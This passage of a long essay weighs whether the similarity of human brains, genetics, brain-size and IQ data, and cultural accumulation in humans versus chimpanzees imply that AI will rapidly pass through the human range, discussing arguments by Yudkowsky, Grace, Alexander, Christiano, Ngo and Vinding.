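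In each of the three larger studies, the person with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. That ratio is about the same as the ratio between the average person and the chimpanzee. The lowest human count, 7.2 billion, is slightly below the chimpanzee's. That overlap is weak evidence, given the missing region, the errors in any such count and the reliance on a single chimpanzee. But if one healthy adult really can have half as many cortical neurons as another, neuron count alone probably can't explain why people talk and chimpanzees don't.

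### A bigger ape brain, or a different one

Yudkowsky claimed that all humans share a design and that the chimpanzee design is remote from it. Herculano-Houzel's work casts some doubt on the second claim. She and her colleagues looked for scaling rules, which are regular relationships across species between features such as a brain's weight and its number of neurons. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain fits every such rule found so far for primates. It weighs what the rules predict for a primate brain with that many neurons, and its cortex contains the predicted share of those neurons. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which is higher than in any other primate.

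The prefrontal cortex, which is on Yudkowsky's list of shared parts, follows the same pattern. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. This goes against the popular idea that human evolution especially enlarged that region, though researchers still dispute this.

If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons, then humans and chimpanzees have much the same brain design too, and something other than design explains the difference in ability. That would support Yudkowsky's broader view that modest physical changes can have huge effects, but it would count against his diagram, which puts a long stretch of "brain-design-distance" between the chimpanzee and the least able human.

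Pittella describes several differences that don't show up in neuron counts. In Broca's area, which controls speech, the branches and contact points through which neurons communicate make up a larger share of the tissue in humans. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the areas for producing and understanding language, is well developed in humans and much reduced in chimpanzees. Every human has a direct connection through this bundle on the left side of the brain, but on the right side 62.5% of people have none, 20% have a weaker one and 17.5% have a robust one. Some features of the wiring are therefore common to all humans, as premise 1 requires, while others vary from person to person.

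### Genes

DNA is the strongest evidence for Premise 1. Two people typically differ at about one letter in a thousand. The original chimpanzee genome paper of 2005 put the difference between humans and chimpanzees at 1.23%, counting only the DNA that a computer could line up between the two species. *MUMmer4*, a later paper on a program for aligning genomes, put it at 1.93%. Its comparison covered 16% more sequence and may have counted more small insertions and deletions. By these figures, a human and a chimpanzee differ twelve to nineteen times as much as two humans do.

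Those percentages leave out DNA that can't be aligned. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published nearly gapless genomes for the chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, siamang and two species of orangutan. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome could not be matched one-to-one with another. These gaps affected five to fifteen times as much DNA as single-letter changes did. The range covers comparisons among all the apes in the study, not just humans and chimpanzees, and part of it reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. People also differ from one another in the larger structure of their DNA, so it would be unfair to compare 12.5% with the single-letter difference between people of one in a thousand.

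Another comparison by Yoo and colleagues does include variation among people. A pangenome is a map that merges many genomes and branches wherever they differ. One of their ape pangenomes had three times as many nodes and connections as earlier human-only ones. These counts also depend on how many genomes are included and which software builds the map, so the factor of three doesn't measure genetic distance, but the difference is in the direction premise 1 predicts.

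They also identified genes that are specific to humans, among them *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, which biologists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. Genes like these are good evidence for premise 1, because they distinguish humans from other species far more than they distinguish one person from another. Percentages of DNA letters are weaker evidence, because they count a change that does nothing the same as one that reshapes the cortex. They show that little DNA differs between two people, but they don't show how much those differences matter.

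### How much brain size explains

Alexander compared brain volumes and, treating size as a very weak proxy for intelligence, suggested that Einstein might be as far above the "village idiot" as the "village idiot" is above a chimpanzee. This argument works only if the people with the largest brains are much more intelligent than the people with the smallest.

Brain size and IQ are only weakly related. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis of the subject at the time, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people in total. It found a correlation of 0.24, on a scale where 1 would mean that brain size predicts IQ perfectly and 0 that it doesn't help at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in IQ that goes with brain size, about 6%. If we picked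 two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Earlier estimates were higher. The first study to use brain scans, in healthy men, found a correlation of 0.51, and a 2005 meta-analysis found 0.33. Pietschnig and colleagues found signs that researchers had reported strong results more readily than weak ones. They also reran their analysis many times, varying which studies they included and how they combined them. Reasonable choices gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26.

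Some researchers think the true correlation is larger, because many studies used short, unreliable tests, and errors in a test weaken any correlation with it. One reanalysis put it at about 0.40 for good tests, which would raise the share explained to 16%. The UK Biobank data lend this some support. Researchers using only a 13-question reasoning test had found a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. Cox and colleagues combined that test with three others, in which people completed patterns, matched symbols to digits, and tapped numbers and letters in alternating order. Brain volume correlated at 0.276 with the general factor behind all four tests, which means brain size explains a little under 8% of the variation. This is probably the most reliable single estimate, because it comes from one large sample with the same kind of scan. The study had 18,426 people with both a scan and at least one test,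 although only about 7,200 to 8,200 of the people with scans had taken all four.

The UK Biobank figure also shows why brain volume is a poor proxy for intelligence. A correlation of 0.276 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 4 IQ points higher (0.276 × 15). The range that covers 95% of the population spans 444 cm³, and people at opposite ends of it would differ by only about 17 points on average. Extending the same relationship down to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's would predict an IQ of about 70. People with an IQ of 70 can hold conversations and chimpanzees can't, so the relationship between brain size and IQ among humans doesn't capture what separates the two species.

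Alexander anticipated part of this. He expected most harmful mutations to make a brain less efficient per unit of mass rather than smaller, so differences in brain volume would understate differences in intelligence. This is plausible, but it means we can't judge how wide the human range is by comparing brain volumes.

### What brain size leaves unexplained

Brain size explains less than 10% of the variation in measured intelligence, at least on the two largest estimates. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations, yet men and women hardly differ in average intelligence. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other features of the brain's structure and connections probably make up for the difference in size.

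Measuring more of those features explains slightly more of the variation in general intelligence. Cox and colleagues combined several measures of the brain's grey and white matter, including the fine structure of its fibres, and could explain 5.4% of the variation among middle-aged people and 13.6% among older people. The figure may be higher for older people because ageing damages some brains more than others, and scans detect some of that damage.

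Starting in the 1830s, researchers in Europe and Russia collected the brains of scientists and artists and examined them closely to find the source of their exceptional talent. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* recounts that they found very little.

Nobody can look at two healthy brains and reliably tell which one belongs to a physicist. This lends some support to the idea that small physical differences can go with large differences in ability. But it also means the differences that matter are hard to find, which makes the physicist's advantage hard to copy.

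### The broken rocket car

According to the takeoff argument, human brains are so similar that someone who can build a dull mind will soon be able to build a brilliant one. Katja Grace (2015) challenged this inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, written for AI Impacts. She argued that the most intelligent people could have better copies of the same design as everyone else, rather than a better design.

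She imagines someone with a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly the same, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than all of them. The owner reasons that because the rocket cars are so similar, the homemade car will soon be as fast as a rocket once it reaches two miles per hour. But a rocket car slowed by a broken fuel tank already has nearly all of a fast one's design. It can be repaired in an afternoon, whereas engineers took about two centuries to get from the first two-mile-per-hour car to a rocket car.

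Grace's other example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than dead people years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to overtake living people.

A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the most important thing, the movement of electrical impulses. Grace agreed and said that this was her point. Two brains can look alike and still differ in a way that matters enormously, as the brains of more and less intelligent people must. The dead brain defeats the general rule that similar structure means a short path from one to the other. A defender of the takeoff argument could restrict the rule to working brains, but they would need to show that the brains of a dull person and a genius *work* in nearly the same way, and comparisons of weight, anatomy and DNA don't establish this.

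The same commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace answered that it would be strange for AI developers to have a good design and only broken versions of it, since the best AI so far is by definition the best anyone has built. This answer is weaker than the rest of her case because developers can improve an AI system without redesigning it, for instance by training the same network for longer or on more data. In 2015 nobody could rule out large gains from this. Whether they were possible depended on how AI responds to more training, and human brains provide no evidence about that.

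### Why people would differ anyway

Grace supported the rocket car analogy with an argument from evolution. Every child is born with roughly 50 to 100 new mutations, most of which have little or no effect. Most mutations that affect a complicated organ are harmful, and natural selection removes them gradually because people who carry more of them tend to leave slightly fewer descendants. The number of harmful mutations people carry levels off when selection removes them as fast as new ones arise.

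As an invented example, suppose that each child has on average one new mutation that harms the brain, and that each such mutation a person carries reduces their expected number of children by 1%. If people carry 50 of these mutations on average, selection removes about half a mutation per person in each generation while one new one arrives, so the average rises. At 100, selection removes as many as arrive, so the average stays there. By chance, most people would then carry between about 80 and 120. If each mutation lowered IQ by half a point, two people at the ends of that range would be 20 points apart.

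In this calculation, people would differ by 20 points whether improving on the human brain were easy or practically impossible, which is why Grace thinks we can learn so little about AI from the spread of human ability. As AI Impacts puts it in a fuller version of the argument, breaking a random piece of a machine will often make it worse, but that doesn't mean that adding a random piece will make it better.

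Grace allows that the spread of human intelligence would be evidence about how hard it is to build smarter machines, but only if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement. She gives no reason to expect such a relationship, and the fuel tank example suggests there isn't one, since a person can puncture a tank without understanding rockets.

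### Many common variants

Genetic research since then fits this account only partly. To find the DNA behind differences in ability, geneticists run genome-wide studies, which test at a very large number of places in the genome whether people with one DNA letter score slightly higher than people with another. Davies, Marioni and colleagues (2016), in *Genome-wide association study of cognitive functions and educational attainment in UK Biobank*, did this with 112,151 people. Such studies have linked intelligence, like height, to a great many common variants, each with a tiny effect. Rare and more damaging mutations also contribute, but they don't seem to be the main source of the differences.

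In the simple version of Grace's account, each harmful mutation should stay rare because selection keeps removing it. But many of the variants are common, and there are a few possible explanations. Some may be so slightly harmful that selection barely affects them, so they can spread through the population by chance. Some may be improvements that are still spreading. Others may be trade-offs that help the brain but have drawbacks elsewhere, such as using more energy.

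These explanations have different implications for AI. If the variants mostly do slight damage, the rocket car analogy still applies, with many small dents in place of one broken tank. Trade-offs would be more encouraging for anyone building a smarter machine. If a variant improves thinking but makes a person need more food, then a better brain was possible, but evolution didn't favor it because of the extra food it required. A computer can draw far more power than a hunter-gatherer could get from food. AI Impacts similarly concedes that if people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thought, this would suggest that scaling up a mind yields large gains. Evidence that new improvements to the brain's architecture were quickly making people more intelligent would likewise suggest that such improvements aren't hard to discover.

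Comparing humans with chimpanzees mildly supports scaling. By Pittella's figures, the human brain uses at least 19% of the body's energy at rest, while a chimpanzee's uses 9–13%. The evidence among humans is weaker, since a brain about 10% larger than average goes with only around 4 more IQ points. Both comparisons are observational, and part of the difference between the species may come from culture rather than brains.

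The genetic findings therefore weaken Grace's conclusion less than they weaken her explanation of why people differ. Whether the variation comes from rare genetic damage or common variants, its size depends on mutation, selection and chance in human populations, none of which measures how long an engineer would take to improve a machine.

If the effects of common genetic variants add up, a person with an unusually favourable combination could be far more intelligent than anyone alive. The physicist Stephen Hsu has estimated how much more intelligent such a person might be. His estimate would make improving *people* look easier than Grace's account does, because the useful changes already exist in people's DNA, but a developer can't copy them into a computer program.

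### The gap between mouse and human

Alexander usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but he thought this one left too much out. Whatever makes people differ, he wrote, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. If so, it is still puzzling that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

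A commenter on Grace's article suggested that chimpanzees are so close to humans in intelligence that the best of 10,000 might match a person with an IQ of 70 on a test of abstract patterns. Grace replied that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human appears to come from improvements in design, whereas the gaps between people could come from departures from the design. If she is right, the gap between mice and humans has a different cause from the gap between two humans, and the size of one doesn't show how quickly engineers could cross the other.

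Grace's reply doesn't fully answer Alexander's complaint, because it explains why the human range might be wide but not how wide it is compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, which is what he wanted to know. He ended up combining her idea with his own. If Einstein is enormously far above any animal, then mutations can make other people much less capable than Einstein while leaving them all well above a chimpanzee, so the human range could be wide even though every human brain follows nearly the same plan. This is coherent, but it assumes the great distance between humans and other animals that he was trying to explain.

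Alexander also saw a less comforting possibility. If evolution made humans so much more intelligent than apes in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. Yoo and colleagues date the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which is short by evolutionary standards. Together with the finding that human brains follow the ordinary primate scaling rules, this is a better argument for fast AI progress than the similarity of human brains, because it concerns an actual series of improvements rather than differences between finished brains. Its weakness is that evolution started from a working ape brain and tested changes on entire populations for millions of years, so it shows only that the improvements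 existed and that blind search could find them with that much time and testing.

### The cost of finding the right changes

Small physical differences can evidently accompany large differences in ability. Chimpanzee and human brains are similar in structure, and two people whose brains look much the same can differ greatly in what they can do. The takeoff argument also requires that engineers could find the changes that matter with little effort.

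Human genetics suggests that even when two people differ very little, the differences that matter can be hard to find. Two people's genomes differ at about one letter in a thousand, which comes to about three million differences in a genome of three billion letters. Geneticists looking for the ones that affect intelligence have had working examples of more and less able brains to compare, but they have still needed samples of more than 100,000 people to detect the tiny effects of individual differences.

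Geneticists can compare people of different abilities, but AI developers whose best system performs like a weak human have no better systems built on the same plan to compare it with. However, developers can change one thing in a program, run it again, and measure the result, which geneticists can't do with people. AI could cross the human range quickly if these experiments need little time and computing power and improvements are common, but it could take decades if the experiments need a lot of both and improvements are rare. We can't infer which will happen from the similarity of human brains, because it would be the same in both cases.

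## What separates humans from chimpanzees

The takeoff argument treats the gap between humans and other apes as a difference in individual intelligence. People usually illustrate the gap with human achievements such as landing on the Moon, which chimpanzees haven't done. But no human could have reached the Moon alone, and people who lived 50,000 years ago, with brains much like ours, couldn't have done it together. Some of the gap must come from language, writing and larger populations. The size of that share matters for AI, because building a slightly more intelligent mind provides only the part of the advantage that comes from individual intelligence.

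### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Researchers can partly separate the effects of brains from those of culture by testing people who haven't absorbed much culture yet. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries in close contact with human keepers, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. None of the apes or children had seen the tests before.

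Ten of the sixteen tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it, or using a noise to find food. The other six were social, such as copying someone's solution to a puzzle or telling what a person was trying and failing to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should lead by about the same amount on both kinds of task. If humans evolved a special ability to learn from one another, the children should match the apes on physical tasks and beat them on social ones.

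| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

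Herrmann and colleagues tested children and chimpanzees on physical and social tasks. The two groups tied on the physical tasks, but the children got about twice as many social tasks right. The researchers concluded that humans have specialized social skills and that general intelligence alone can't explain the difference.

The result is less clear when the tasks are considered individually. The tie on causality depends on a single-trial task, using a stick to pull in a reward, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and only 23% of the children succeeded. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, averaging about 80% to the chimpanzees' 63%. On the social tasks, about two thirds of the children's lead comes from learning by demonstration, which had only three trials. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including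 other people's thoughts.

The researchers also considered whether apes do badly because the testers are human. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no clear difference whether the partner was a human or another ape. In a separate test, the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects.

A larger limitation is that the chimpanzees and toddlers were at different stages of development. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is approaching adulthood, while a toddler's reasoning about objects will improve for many years. Defenders of the cultural view attribute much of that improvement to what children learn from others, but children's brains are also maturing, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. It shows that chimpanzees match toddlers on some physical tasks, which is far from matching adults.

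The children's scores also varied about as much as the apes', relative to the average. Since the averages on the physical tasks were equal, many chimpanzees must have outscored many children. On these tests, at least, humans don't form a tight cluster far above the apes.

### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

On one memory test, a chimpanzee seemed to beat adult humans. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University flashed five numerals on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds, then covered them with white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% right, and none of the nine humans came close.

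However, the humans had no practice, while Ayumu had practised extensively on a version without time pressure. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reported that two people matched Ayumu after practising. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010), two university students scored 93% and 97% after training. Science News reported that Matsuzawa was still convinced that chimpanzees have better working memory. He has also reported chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight numerals, which is much harder than five.

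One exceptional chimpanzee and four trained people are too few to reveal much about the two species. The studies don't establish that chimpanzees have better memories, though people still make the claim. They do show how much practice can affect such comparisons. Human adults have had decades of practice at following instructions and handling symbols before they take most tests, so part of their lead over apes may come from training.

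### How knowledge accumulates

If toddlers and chimpanzees reason about objects about equally well, the large gap that later develops between them needs another explanation. Seed and Tomasello (2010) write that all primates share a basic understanding of objects and space, and that humans' unique skills very likely evolved fairly recently, along with a cultural way of life. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who also worked on the study with Herrmann, traces those skills to cooperation. People form shared goals, direct one another's attention and teach, so children can build on what earlier generations worked out.

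Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, put more weight on faithful copying. A small improvement in learning can greatly increase what a group can do. Suppose each generation of a group makes one useful discovery, and children learn a fixed share of what their parents knew. If they learn half, the group's knowledge levels off at two discoveries, because each generation then loses one and gains one. If they learn 90%, it levels off at ten, and if they learn 99%, at a hundred. The group that learns 99% ends up knowing ten times as much as the group that learns 90%, even though its members are no better at inventing.

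Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) includes many cases of intelligent people failing without the right culture. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers skipped some of the steps, and both died. A reader summarizing Henrich in the comments on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about the chimpanzee analogy, adds that some isolated societies lost complex technology such as boats when their populations fell too low, presumably without any change in their brains.

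The post argues that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them, and chimpanzees haven't remade the forest to suit themselves. If power rose smoothly with intelligence, we might expect smaller versions of human dominance throughout the animal kingdom. The post suggests that a qualitative difference separates humans from other animals instead. A commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. Chapman goes too far, since early humans had fire, spears and cooked food, but he is right that most of the growth in human power came long after the brain reached its present size.

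Boyd and Richerson (1996) proposed an explanation for why culture didn't accumulate in other species. A brain that is good at copying complicated skills takes a lot of energy, and it is useful only if there are complicated skills to copy. But those skills can build up only if many individuals already copy well. The first good copier in a group of poor ones gains almost nothing, so natural selection doesn't favour it. A species can stay stuck for millions of years, until better copying spreads for some other reason and culture starts to accumulate.

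### Chimpanzee culture

Chimpanzees have traditions too. Neighbouring groups use different tools and techniques, which young chimpanzees learn from others. Researchers disagree about whether chimpanzee culture accumulates, so that individuals acquire skills they couldn't have invented on their own.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) tested this in two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They set up a puzzle box that gave out peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. In three months, no chimpanzee worked this out. The researchers then taught one member of each group, and 14 others learned the skill. The pattern of who learned and when was consistent with learning by watching chimpanzees that already knew how.

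Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic links among wild chimpanzee populations with the tools each population used. Populations connected by past migration were especially likely to share the most complex tool sets, which suggests that migrating females carried the techniques. The evidence is indirect, because nobody saw the techniques spread or one group improve on another's.

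These studies strongly suggest that chimpanzees can pass on some things they couldn't have invented. But most of the chimpanzees in Zambia never learned to use the box, and no chimpanzee tradition has produced anything like a long series of improvements. In terms of the hypothetical example, chimpanzees seem to retain some of each generation's discoveries, but too few to accumulate many.

### Reasoning about relations

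Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that the gap between humans and other animals lies in individual minds and is a difference of kind rather than degree. They accepted that animals learn a great deal about what they can perceive, but thought animals can't reason about relations between relations. A person can see that a pair of identical cups is like a pair of identical shoes because the items within each pair match, even though cups don't look like shoes. The same ability lets a child see that an atom is in some ways like a solar system, or an engineer apply an idea about water to electricity.

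Some chimpanzees have passed tests that seem to require this. Penn and his co-authors replied that an animal can often pass by noticing something simpler, for instance that one display looks more varied than another. They argued similarly about tool use and reading other animals' minds. A chimpanzee may have no concept of what a rival sees and still learn that a rival facing the food will fight for it.

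If they are right, the cultural account gets cause and effect partly backwards. People can build on one another's discoveries because they can grasp *why* a technique works and transfer it to a new problem. The toddlers' better performance on problems with hidden causes fits this fairly well. One weakness is that researchers can attribute almost any animal's success to some simpler rule, but rarely look as hard for one behind a child's success. The argument also does little to explain why people with this ability went so long without farming or writing.

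The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have absorbed little human culture. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son. After nine months she still couldn't speak a word, while their son had begun to copy her food calls. Chimpanzees have little control over their voices, but apes later taught sign language also fell far short of ordinary toddlers. Culture evidently depends on abilities that apes lack or have only weakly. The size of those differences is still an open question, and a small one could be sufficient if it made copying good enough for knowledge to accumulate.

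### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind. He wrote that over about five million years, our ancestors' brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and they went from living like apes to being capable of science. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed. But tools, campfires and brain sizes in the fossil record suggest that it was steady or accelerated slightly.

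Yudkowsky supported this with an argument about energy, which brains use a lot of. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work on slightly less energy. If more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would then favour a smaller brain, just as a household with enough light spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. He inferred that better brain design had increased the benefit of extra brain tissue relative to the energy it used, and that neither bigger brains nor better thinking had run into sharply diminishing returns.

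Population genetics provides another check. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole species, and takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to over two million years. If improvements to the brain had come to offer so small an advantage, human evolution would almost have stopped.

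Yudkowsky concluded that human engineers, who can plan ahead, unlike evolution, shouldn't find the last stretch unusually hard either. He imagined them taking eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and said he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because human intelligence looked to him like icing on a cake that apes already have. That comparison fits poorly with the long distance between chimpanzee and human in his 2008 diagram. He did allow that the difference in design could be large, because selection on brains probably intensified.

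The argument is good evidence that intelligence does not get drastically harder to improve somewhere between ape and human. It is weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, which evolution never explored. It also measures the benefits of intelligence by number of offspring. Yudkowsky conceded that if our ancestors preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, small gains in ability would have brought outsized gains in offspring that wouldn't carry over to an AI working on a scientific problem. The argument also doesn't address how much living people differ in intelligence, so it could be entirely right even if the human range is wide.

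He also raised the cultural objection himself. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. To the extent that numbers and writing explain how humans came to build nuclear weapons, individual brains explain less of it. If humans gained most of their power by crossing a threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, AI can't repeat the gain by crossing it again.

### What evolution was selecting for

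Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply to the evolutionary argument in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He agreed that humans became far more powerful than apes in a short time, but argued that evolution was selecting for leaving descendants, not for this kind of power. A chimpanzee with slightly more talent for technology would have had no more offspring. That talent could therefore stay near zero for millions of years and then rise quickly as a side effect, even while evolution made smooth progress on survival and reproduction.

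AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements early. On this view, chimpanzees are useless as engineers because evolution never selected them for engineering, and an AI with similar general ability could already be worth a lot of money. Humans might still outperform chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by much less.

Boyd and Richerson's account of copying gives Christiano's argument a mechanism it otherwise lacks. In their account, the ability to copy is valuable, but natural selection couldn't favour it in small steps because the first steps brought no benefit. A developer who wanted AI systems to learn from one another could work on that ability directly, even if early versions weren't useful.

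A later exchange was mainly about whether developers would actually do this. A reader commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that evaluates and criticizes Christiano's reply, thought simple changes would probably make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since something similar must have happened to our ancestors. The question was whether AI developers would overlook such changes. If they pursue every simple and powerful change as soon as it becomes possible, progress should be fairly smooth. A jump could still come from an ability that nobody had thought to measure or reward.

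This last possibility is realistic. Developers first train language models to predict the next word of a text, and many of the models' useful abilities emerge as by-products, much as the human ability to do engineering was a by-product of selection for having offspring. The analogy is only partial because developers, unlike evolution, test for those abilities and put more money into whatever works. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities with an obvious market and weaker for those whose value would become clear only after many AI systems had them.

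### A step from zero to one

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the human lead over chimpanzees consists largely of two steps that no species or machine can take again. One is from no symbolic language to a language that can express physics and biology. The other is from no cumulative technology to tools that each generation improves. Better theories and machines will come, but he thinks that going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology is a bigger leap than any refinement of biology could be. He also stresses that most of this progress happened through culture, between early and modern humans rather than between apes and early humans.

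Vinding therefore rejects the idea that AI will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. He points out that humans already know physical limits and economic principles that will apply to any future mind. This knowledge offers limited comfort, because someone can know that an opponent must obey the laws of physics and still have no idea what the opponent will do next.

The research on chimpanzee culture also suggests that the step didn't start from exactly zero, and Yudkowsky questioned whether humans have completed it. People communicate slowly, through speech and writing. If minds could pass complete skills to one another, humanity might be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%. He granted that the first 1% could have brought most of the benefit, but asked why the printing press seemed to bring even larger gains than writing or speech had if the big gain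 came from crossing the threshold once. He was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed such thresholds, but was very sceptical that none remained.

In a written debate with Yudkowsky (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo said the rapid rise of humans had once persuaded him that AI would rise in the same way. After looking into the details, he came to think that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of that rise, and that AI training would have no such shift. Yudkowsky answered that the history of AI would probably contain odd thresholds of its own, which seem unlikely only because nobody knows that history yet. Ngo replied that people would make these thresholds less abrupt by doing whatever AI still couldn't. He argued that early humans, too, would have risen more gradually if they'd had an older civilization to learn from.

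Ngo also asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said science might never get much past its present point, because humans are only barely capable of it. This helps explain how a modest change in brains could have such large effects. It also implies that a difference of 30 points, well inside the human range, could determine whether a civilization ever builds advanced AI.

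### What AI systems could share

Even if the birth of culture was a one-time event, AI could gain something comparable by sharing knowledge better than people do. Copying a book exactly doesn't pass on the skill it describes, so every surgeon has to spend years learning what the previous generation knew. But once developers have trained an AI system to do something, they can run thousands of copies with the same skill. In the invented example, this copying raises the share of knowledge passed on to 100%, so the stock of knowledge never levels off.

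Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI systems could also grow and connect in ways that brains can't, and compared the effect to human communication "but squared". Ngo pointed out that it was then hard to improve a trained neural network's performance by giving it more computing power. Developers have since done this by training models to reason at length before they answer, so his objection is much weaker now than it was in 2021.

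A better objection is that language models have already had most of the benefit of human culture, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines someone in 1950 with a modern training program and enough computing power, but no internet to train on, and doubts that the resulting model could do much. If so, some of these models' apparent intelligence is the accumulated work of the people who wrote the text. Models can absorb that work quickly because it already exists, but new knowledge still requires experiments and proofs.

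*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they learn during their lives. Culture suddenly let our ancestors pass on what they learned as well. AI training never had this obstacle, because a network keeps what it learned from one training step to the next, so AI can't make a similar jump by overcoming it.

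This argument is convincing about training, but less so about what happens afterward. When one copy of a model discovers something new while doing a job, the other copies don't automatically gain that knowledge. They usually have to read about it, as people do, or wait until developers train a new version. If developers found an efficient and reliable way to merge what thousands of copies learn each day, they would remove an obstacle that today's systems share with animals. The gain would depend on how often the copies discover different things, since a thousand identical systems may well produce the same ideas and mistakes.

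### What to expect just above human level

If individual intelligence explains most of the human lead over apes, then a modest change in brains was enough to get from cracking nuts to building nuclear reactors, and the next modest change might matter as much. An AI slightly better than the best scientist could therefore contribute far more than one extra scientist would. One company's system could then become far more capable than any other before competitors had time to copy it.

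If the cultural account is right, an AI takeoff would start less dramatically. An AI slightly more intelligent than the best human would, like a very good new colleague, still depend on other people's results and have to wait for experiments to finish. Its effect on the world would grow with the number of copies and how fast they work, and a rival with a slightly weaker system but more computers might keep up.

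If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, a rapid takeoff depends on whether AI acquires a way of representing the world that people lack, just as people can represent relations that apes can't. Without such an ability, an AI could outperform the best humans on every existing test and still bring only steady gains. An AI could also acquire such an ability while still worse than people at many ordinary tasks.

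If sharing knowledge is what matters, the level of any single system is a poor guide to when AI progress will speed up. Many AI systems, each no better than a competent human researcher, might advance quickly once each could use what any of them had learned. They might change much more than a single system well above human level that had no way to pass on its skills.

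## How widely people differ in what they can do

People with nearly identical brains could still differ greatly in what they can do. Researchers who have measured people's performance have found that the best do two or three times as well as the worst on some tasks, and at least fifty times as well on others.

### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, who later created the IQ tests that bear his name, was chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York when he published *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). In it, he asked whether the large differences people see among one another are real or only apparent. He found about ninety usable measurements in the published literature, from samples ranging from about 200 people to 96,239 American soldiers. Some measured physical traits, such as height, pulse rate and heart weight, and others measured abilities, such as tapping, sorting cards and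 stringing discs.

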